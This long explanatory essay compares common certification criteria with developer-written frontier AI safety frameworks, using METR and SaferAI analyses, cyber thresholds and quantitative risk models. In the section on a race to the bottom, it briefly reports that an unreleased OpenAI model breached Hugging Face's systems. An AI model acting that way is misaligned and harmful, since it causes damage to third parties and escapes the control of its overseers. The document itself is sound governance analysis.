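# Common criteria versus developer-defined standards in certifying AI safety frameworks

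## What a safety certificate attests and who writes its standard

A safety framework is a published document that sets out how an artificial intelligence (AI) developer will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Developers began writing them voluntarily in 2023. Three US states have since required them by law, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The debate is now about which outside parties should check the frameworks and what standard they should use.

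The outside body can hold every developer to the same requirements, known as common criteria. It can instead hold each developer to the promises in that developer's own framework, which is a developer-defined standard, or it can apply criteria that it drew up itself. The choice determines whether a certificate means that two developers met the same requirements or that each met requirements it had set for itself.

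### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks center on an if-then promise. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop. In late 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

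METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, went through the frameworks of twelve companies and picked out nine common elements. Besides capability thresholds, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists:

- security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
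- conditions for halting development
- tests that draw out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for those tests
- internal and external accountability
- a procedure for revising the framework

Several companies leave out one or more of these, and the content under each heading varies a good deal.

The idea came from METR itself, then called ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to state which abilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point going further would be too dangerous. A good policy, in its view, also had to explain how tests would catch early warning signs, whether the developer was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could verify that it kept its commitments. METR saw voluntary promises as a first step that companies could take quickly and as practice for later standards, audits and regulation, but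 did not expect them to contain the risk.

Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also set its own definition of catastrophic risk, which covered only large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, that an AI model would directly cause and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. The British government, preparing to host an AI safety summit, pressed other companies to publish their policies too. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the practice as setting risk thresholds in advance, tying specific safeguards to each, and being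 prepared to pause if the safeguards were missing.

At the next summit, in Seoul, companies made this a collective promise. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits every signatory not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so the limits can differ between companies. Each must explain how it arrived at its thresholds,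 and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed them.

### Certification, accreditation and audit

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a developer, framework or product meets a stated standard. For example, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Readers can look up that standard to judge what the certificate is worth. If a certificate names no standard, they can learn from it only that someone approved of something.

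Accreditation, one level above certification, is an authority's recognition that a certifier is competent and independent. In education and health care, the word also covers the approval of a school or hospital. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for AI model evaluators. An accredited certifier can still apply a weak standard, because accreditation assesses the certifier rather than the standard.

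An "audit" can check whether a company's information is accurate, whether the company meets a standard, or both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) first defines two smaller tasks. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, and it gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate "and/or that applicable standards are being met". Under this definition, an auditor can confirm every claim a company makes without asking whether those claims together establish safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check both accuracy and compliance with standards, and they regard a meaningful set of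 standards to audit against as critical.

Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a "review", which checks a company against its own voluntary rules, from an "audit", which checks it against obligations imposed by law. State legislation has blurred this distinction. Once a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, the same check becomes a legal audit, even though the developer still wrote the framework.

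Many current proposals would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government designates or licenses to examine AI developers or systems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, writes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes three things: standards for what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. A certificate is a form of evidence. Even an honest, expert certificate can be of little use if the standard behind it is weak or if failing has no consequences.

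### Compliance and adequacy

An outsider can assess a developer with a safety framework in two ways. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework promises. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. The Seoul text already included this distinction in its request that companies explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and, separately, their adherence to it.

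A company's framework is often too loose for an auditor to judge compliance, though having a document to work from makes compliance look like the easier question. Homewood and colleagues point to OpenAI's first framework, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and to a clause in Anthropic's under which the company "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot find a breach of that clause because it permits consultation without requiring it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of the same twelve companies, similarly found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

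When a framework uses words like "robust" or "appropriate", an auditor can apply the text as it stands, in which case almost any conduct may pass, or translate it into a list of specific controls and check each one. Homewood and colleagues favour the second approach for more ambitious reviews. It makes the audit more precise, but it also means the auditor partly writes the standard, because the auditor has to decide what those words require in practice.

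If there is no written minimum standard, an assessor judging whether a framework is adequate must decide what level of risk is acceptable, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one. If an authority writes the minimum, the authority makes that political judgement, and the assessor only has to compare the framework with the minimum and test whether the models meet both.

### Three possible authors

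A legislature, regulator or official standards body can write the standard, in which case the same criteria bind every developer. The criteria may prescribe everything or set only a floor, which developers' own standards may exceed but not fall below. ARI's blueprint proposes a federal floor, on the principle that developers should have input into the standards but not write them.

The developer can write the standard, as under California's Senate Bill 53, which sets the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide the content. In the passage METR quotes, the bill requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic capabilities.

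Alternatively, the certifier can write the standard. It proposes criteria, an authority approves them, and developers seek its certificate. The criteria are the same for every developer that uses that certifier but may differ between certifiers.

### Two developers, opposite verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters who writes the standard. Developer A promises never to release a model whose safeguards fail in more than 1 of 1,000 attempts by testers to extract help with biological weapons. Developer B sets its limit at 50 in 1,000. Each releases five models in a year. Four of A's models stay within its limit, but the fifth fails 3 times in 1,000 and A releases it anyway. B's models all fail between 30 and 40 times in 1,000, which is within B's limit. An authority is considering a common minimum standard under which no developer may set a limit above 10 failures in 1,000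 or release a model that exceeds 10.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Own limit (failures per 1,000 attempts) | 1 | 50 |
| Worst model released | 3 | 40 |
| Verdict of a compliance audit | Fail, one breach | Pass |
| Verdict under a common floor of 10 | Pass | Fail |

A hospital that chooses a supplier by compliance certificate will buy from B, whose best model fails ten times as often as A's worst. To avoid this mistake, the hospital would have to read both frameworks and compare the limits itself. Yet Brundage and colleagues consider it a main benefit of auditing that buyers without deep expertise can rely on a common reference point instead of doing that work. Compliance verdicts cannot provide that reference point while developers' underlying promises differ, because the verdicts are not comparable.

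The common floor leads the hospital to the right supplier, but it omits information that a regulator would need. Developer A released a model that it had promised not to release, and a regulator would want to know why. Perhaps a test came back late, or perhaps a manager overruled the safety team, in which case the next lapse could be much worse. Certification against the floor alone would not reveal the broken promise. It also would not distinguish A from a third developer whose models all fail 9 times in 1,000.

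The two checks also give the developers different incentives. Under a compliance audit, A's easiest remedy is to raise its limit from 1 to 5. It will then pass next year with the same models and no gain in safety. B has no reason to change anything. If the regulator enforces the floor instead, B must improve its safeguards or leave the market, while A could let its own slip to 10 without penalty. A regulator learns the most by running both checks, which show that A is safer but exceeded its own limit once, and that B reliably meets a limit that was always too lax.

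The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the authority chose a sensible limit, since both developers would pass at 60 and both would fail at 2. The second is that A and B count failures in the same way. If A hires far more skilled attackers than B does, 3 and 30 do not measure the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports that assessors design their studies differently because they lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. A common minimum standard therefore needs a common test, which may be harder to agree on than the number.

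### What each side claims

The case for common criteria is that they make certificates comparable and set a minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues add a market argument for rigorous auditing, which applies more strongly to a shared minimum. Careful developers pay for their precautions, while careless ones can make similar claims for less money. If every developer must meet the same minimum, the careless ones lose some of that advantage.

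Critics can answer that nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, for linking a model's abilities to those levels, or for choosing the right safeguards. An authority that fixes a threshold under these conditions is partly guessing, and it may be slow to correct the guess. Anthropic made this point about its own rules in 2023, when it contrasted the stable biosafety levels with a field that would need "rapid iteration and course correction". If common criteria miss a danger, every developer certified under them may miss it too. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT reports that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

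Developer-defined standards avoid some of these problems. Developers know their own systems best, as ARI concedes while arguing against letting them write the rules. They can set a threshold to suit their model and revise it when a test turns out to be useless. Bengio and colleagues observe that differences between frameworks make standardisation harder but may also show over time which approaches work.

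The objection is that nothing in the arrangement stops a developer from behaving like B. Its limits may be lax and its language vague, and it can change either when they become inconvenient. The Seoul commitments allow a company to alter its approach if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy after a year, and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the changes to practical experience. Standards should improve through experience, but a company backing away from an inconvenient promise would give the same explanation. Compliance auditors cannot tell the difference because they check only against the current text. METR's original proposal even allowed that, in some scenarios, a developer might keep scaling up its models if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, and said openly that continuing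 was no longer safe.

Some people favor a mix of common and differing standards. Brundage wants standards to converge enough that several pressures push developers towards the same thing, but to differ enough that a bare minimum does not crowd out continuous improvement. *Purpose of Evaluation*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, sketches a baseline of common elements with additional modules for particular sectors or for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

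Most of these arguments are predictions, and frontier AI is too new for experience to have settled them. Banks, hospitals, professional schools and makers of secure IT products have worked much longer under mixtures of common and self-written standards. Their record, along with the first AI laws, is the best available test of whether common criteria bring rigour and self-written ones drift.

### Two kinds of fragmentation

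Each camp accuses the other of causing fragmentation, but they tend to mean different things by it. Fragmentation between developers occurs when each company has its own thresholds and tests, as with A and B, so outsiders cannot compare them. Fragmentation between jurisdictions occurs when governments impose different requirements on the same company. Brundage means the latter when he prefers one federal law to "a patchwork of US state policies".

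Governments anticipated both problems in Seoul. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a risk becomes severe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Companies would still decide when to withhold their own models.

Reducing fragmentation among developers can increase it among jurisdictions, and vice versa. If ten states each require each developer to follow its own framework, developer A can follow one document in all ten, but no state can compare A with developer B. If each state instead writes its own common criteria, every state can rank A against B, but A must satisfy ten rulebooks and may pass in one state with a model that fails in another. Only criteria common to both developers and jurisdictions would remove both problems, and that requires governments to agree on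 the threshold as well as on the need for one.

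## How far developers' own safety frameworks differ

The invented developers A and B each set a numerical limit on how often its safeguards could fail. Real developers had not done this by 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI found no such limit in any of the twelve published frameworks. Outsiders therefore have to compare companies by the topics their frameworks cover and how they are worded.

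### Nine elements in twelve policies

In December 2025 METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of its nine common elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal and external accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for revising the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
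| Timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out full abilities | 7 |

Six of the twelve companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere has only four, and its policy contains neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment or development. Nine companies set thresholds, and each of them also names a condition for halting one or the other, so they have a complete if-then promise on paper.

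Developers' safety frameworks cover different dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. G42 covers only the first two, while Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI were each certified as following their own frameworks, the certification would cover manipulation only at Google DeepMind.

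Counting elements also gives firm and vague promises equal weight. xAI is among the nine companies with a condition for halting deployment, but it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria to measure how strong a framework's provisions are, as well as whether they are present. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance to frontier AI. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

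The researchers scored all twelve companies on every criterion, on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, producing 780 scores. A phrase like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Within each dimension, they weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance.

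Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low score reflects how far a framework is from practice in older industries, not how dangerous the company's models are. The scores also show differences that don't appear in METR's count. Microsoft and Anthropic both have all nine elements, but Microsoft scored 18%, about half of Anthropic's total.

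The researchers identify risk analysis and evaluation as the weakest dimension, although risk identification has a slightly lower median score (16% against 17%). Ten companies scored below 22% on risk analysis and evaluation, and a company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would reach only 39%. No company states its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none demonstrates that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the level it accepts.

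The figures that companies do give differ widely. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a certifier used each company's own figures, the threshold for OpenAI would be at least ten times higher in casualties and a hundred times higher in dollars than the one for xAI.

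The ranking depends partly on the rubric. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another index, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also counts work such as safety research and published reports on individual models. SaferAI counted all public documents in its first round of scoring, in 2024.

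The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to treat that placing with caution. The bottom three places are more stable, since Magic, Naver and Cohere hold them with or without governance.

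However they are weighted, these scores do not measure whether a framework is adequate. A company earns credit for defining a capability threshold even if a dangerous model could fall below it, and for making promises it does not keep. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

### Three treatments of cyber risk

The wording of a threshold can matter more than any score, because it determines when a company has to act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each deal with cyberattacks differently.

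OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber ability, High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches High if it can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It reaches Critical if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

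Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical level for cyber in terms of harm. A model reaches that level when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this a capability level and tests for it, but its assessors also have to judge what attackers would do with the capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It has none for cyber operations, which METR had listed among the risks that the 2025 version covered. Anthropic may still address cyber risk elsewhere, since it describes the policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and meets wider legal requirements through separate documents.

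| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Basis of the cyber threshold | What the model can do | Expected harm from its use | No cyber threshold |
| Result of crossing the top level | Safeguards during development and before release | Security for the weights, and safeguards before external release | None under this policy |

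A model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided would reach OpenAI's Critical level as soon as tests established that ability. Google would also need a forecast of the harm. If the model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 1 in 100, it would add $1 billion a year in expected harm. If software firms then started using similar models to repair flaws first, and the added chance fell to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would drop to $10 million a year, though the model would be as capable as before. It would still meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it may no longer meet Google's, depending on what Google counts as severe. Under Anthropic's policy, it would cross no cyber threshold at either point, though it might cross the threshold for automated research.

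If the wording is based on a model's abilities, tests can show whether the model has them, but an ability may matter little once defences improve. Wording based on expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but two honest assessors could forecast very different amounts of harm.

The companies may be moving closer together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reports emerging agreement among member firms on core cyber thresholds, but notes that clear thresholds are hard to set because flaws constantly appear and disappear. The framework versions Google and Anthropic published in April and July still differ in the ways described here, so any agreement has yet to produce a common threshold.

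### Moving thresholds

A framework can also be hard to compare with its own earlier versions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The two most recent changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SaferAI's researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced those versions.

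One of Anthropic's revisions shows how this affects a compliance audit. The first version of its policy required tests of dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its most recent round three days late, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A five-month gap, which would have breached the old policy, complies with the new one. An auditor could issue a clean report every year without revealing that the required frequency had halved. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and gave a plausible reason for the change, which may well have been an improvement, but a finding of compliance after the change refers to a different requirement than one before it.

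Other companies have explained less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. The draft was not binding, and the order of events does not prove that the results prompted the deletion. But an auditor using the final framework could not have applied the thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded.

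Google DeepMind made a subtler change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Without a fixed period, the baseline can rise as progress speeds up, so a later model may have to accelerate progress more to cross the same threshold.

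Revisions can also tighten a framework. Google's version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe, though not for cyber. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies and a log of its changes, so outsiders can at least judge each change.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

Critics of self-written standards fear a race to the bottom, in which each developer weakens its framework because its rivals have weaker ones. The leading companies make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

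Google's assessors may consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, since releasing Google's model would then add less risk. Google may also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

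Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

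Clauses like these would allow a race to weaken safeguards. Suppose three companies each allow their safeguards to be as weak as those on the least-protected comparable model. If one company halves its protection, the other two can do the same without breaking their own rules, and all three pass their compliance audits.

There is only weak evidence that developers are weakening their frameworks in response to one another. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind added its clause on rivals that September, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, a sequence that fits the theory. But Anthropic's May 2025 text already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent ones, and METR's original 2023 proposal contained a similar exception. The companies may have copied one another or reached the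 same conclusion from the same incentives. SaferAI's researchers raise the possibility of collective weakening but do not test it. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others pressed on, had "not yet arisen".

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since strengthened its safeguards, and that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is OpenAI's own account, and the accident seems to have contributed more to the changes than any rival's example did. Still, OpenAI's practice became stricter in 2026 under a framework that it had loosened in 2025, so the text of a framework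 is a poor guide to whether a company's practice is becoming stricter or looser.

A strong framework may also lead other developers to improve theirs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's first policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and notes that state laws later took up the idea. The blogger also argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make coordination between developers and governments harder. Anthropic gave a mixed assessment of its own influence, saying that parts of its plan "have played out as we hoped, but others have not", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

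If Anthropic is right about the incentives, its argument supports a common minimum standard that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic largely agrees, and thinks the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to oversee all frontier developers, with countries harmonising their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

### The case for variety, and what older standards offer

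Differences between frameworks can be useful while the science is young, because companies try different approaches. On 16 of the 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers. Naver tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, and G42 to annual external audits. A company that adopted the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out, but other companies can still copy those provisions.

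Few developers have copied the best provisions in existing frameworks. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75% but the median company scores 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, so AI developers hardly need years of experiment to discover them. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined would score only 39%, and the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet. The case for letting standards vary is therefore much stronger for measuring danger than for deciding who inside a company can stop a release. Common criteria could start with governance and leave more room for different methods of measurement.

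Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view by a different method in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. Their Oxford-led memo compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, chiefly the general standard ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The memo and the scoring study are not fully independent, because some of the memo's authors work at SaferAI, including one who also worked on the scoring study.

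According to the memo, developers have introduced tools that the standards rarely contain, such as capability thresholds and stress tests by outsiders, and some have set up channels for reporting serious incidents. But they often don't state basic matters, including what they mean by risk, why they chose a threshold and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover these matters systematically, but they are abstract and were not written for frontier AI. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy in under three years.

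Ziosi and colleagues consider it normal for developers in a new field to set their own practices, and they see harmonisation as a welcome next step. They recommend that future standards require developers to justify each threshold and tie it to severity and likelihood, so that certifiers and other outsiders can compare levels across frameworks. For cyber risks, OpenAI would have to estimate the harm that follows from the abilities it lists, and Google would have to explain what severe harm means and how likely it must be.

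ISO 31000 gives an organisation a process for judging risk but lets it choose its own limits, so two developers could both follow the standard faithfully while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. Preventing this would require a shared threshold, which researchers have begun trying to derive.

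## Deriving common risk thresholds: a trial in three areas

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the differing thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common ones for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They produced usable tests for cyberattacks and automated AI research, but no numerical threshold for biological weapons.

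They use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed it. Companies may still set stricter thresholds. The measurement has to be shared because the same limit does not bind two companies equally if they test differently, as with developers A and B.

### Measuring harm instead of ability

Most company thresholds describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

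A risk threshold can use the same unit for every danger, so a company does not accidentally treat one more strictly than another. It also fixes the limit in advance, which makes it harder to decide after testing that whatever the tests found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose assumptions that keep the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

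Anterola and colleagues follow this advice for cyber and biological risk. Their formula for each type of attack is:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They apply it with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first to isolate the harm that AI adds, and sum the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and less than 1 for restricted access.

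The formula's structure comes from researchers at SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues choose representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI with a given test score would change each step, and combine the experts' ranges by repeated random sampling. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already demonstrated the use of expert estimates in preliminary form. The full method can take each expert a month of part-time work for a single scenario. It also probably understates risk where rare disasters cause most of the damage, because the experts estimate averages.

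*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one of them, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The humans disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the AI became more capable. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues skipped the expert panel and the sampling, so their results are single figures without ranges.

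### A cyber calculation

The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. Two of these cover attacks by capable criminal groups on large organisations, with 75,000 attempts a year between them. Half of the attempts succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $150 billion.

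Now suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The authors assume that the number of attempts would rise by 10%, or 7,500, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. This adds 7,500 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $18 billion a year. The original 75,000 attempts add nothing to this figure because the authors assume they would succeed no more often than before.

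Across all ten types of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion in damage a year, nearly three-quarters of it from small, high-volume crimes. The paper compares this total with $1 billion, a figure from state laws on catastrophic risk. The comparison is rough because those laws count the damage from one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total across many.

The total depends on the starting estimate and the form of release. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

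| Form of release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The conclusion about public access hardly depends on the starting estimate. Even if cybercrime cost only the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, public access would add about $2.3 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI gives defenders no help, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that either. If defenders cancelled out all of the extra high-volume crime, $18.25 billion of the added cost would remain.

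The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker. If vetting let through slightly more than three times as much harm as the authors assume, the central estimate would rise from $0.32 billion to over $1 billion. To check that assumption, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users bypass the model's refusals, and how well the company protects its accounts and weights. No authority can yet compel companies to supply that evidence for a shared minimum standard.

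### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Published estimate from surveys and security spending |
| Success rate of extra attacks on large organisations | 60% | Test result from a simulated network |
| Division of the $500 billion among types of attack | Ten shares | Authors' assumption, adjusted to reach the total |
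| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20%, by type | Authors' assumption |
| Success rates of other extra attacks | 0.1% to 30%, by type | Authors' assumption |
| Effect of the form of release | From near 0 to 2 | Authors' assumption |

The 60% comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that success in a simulation does not directly measure success against real companies. They also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step and got 8.4%, which would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

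The total would fall only to about $52 billion. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because the assumed increase in high-volume crime does not depend on the test. Both that model and Mythos Preview would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit. The dollar figure can support an argument about how to release capable models, but it is nearly useless for telling them apart.

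### A cyber threshold without the dollars

The floor Anterola and colleagues propose is based only on the test. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones from start to finish at least some of the time. Every developer would run the test with the same supporting software, the same number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues say this floor would stand even if their harm figures changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

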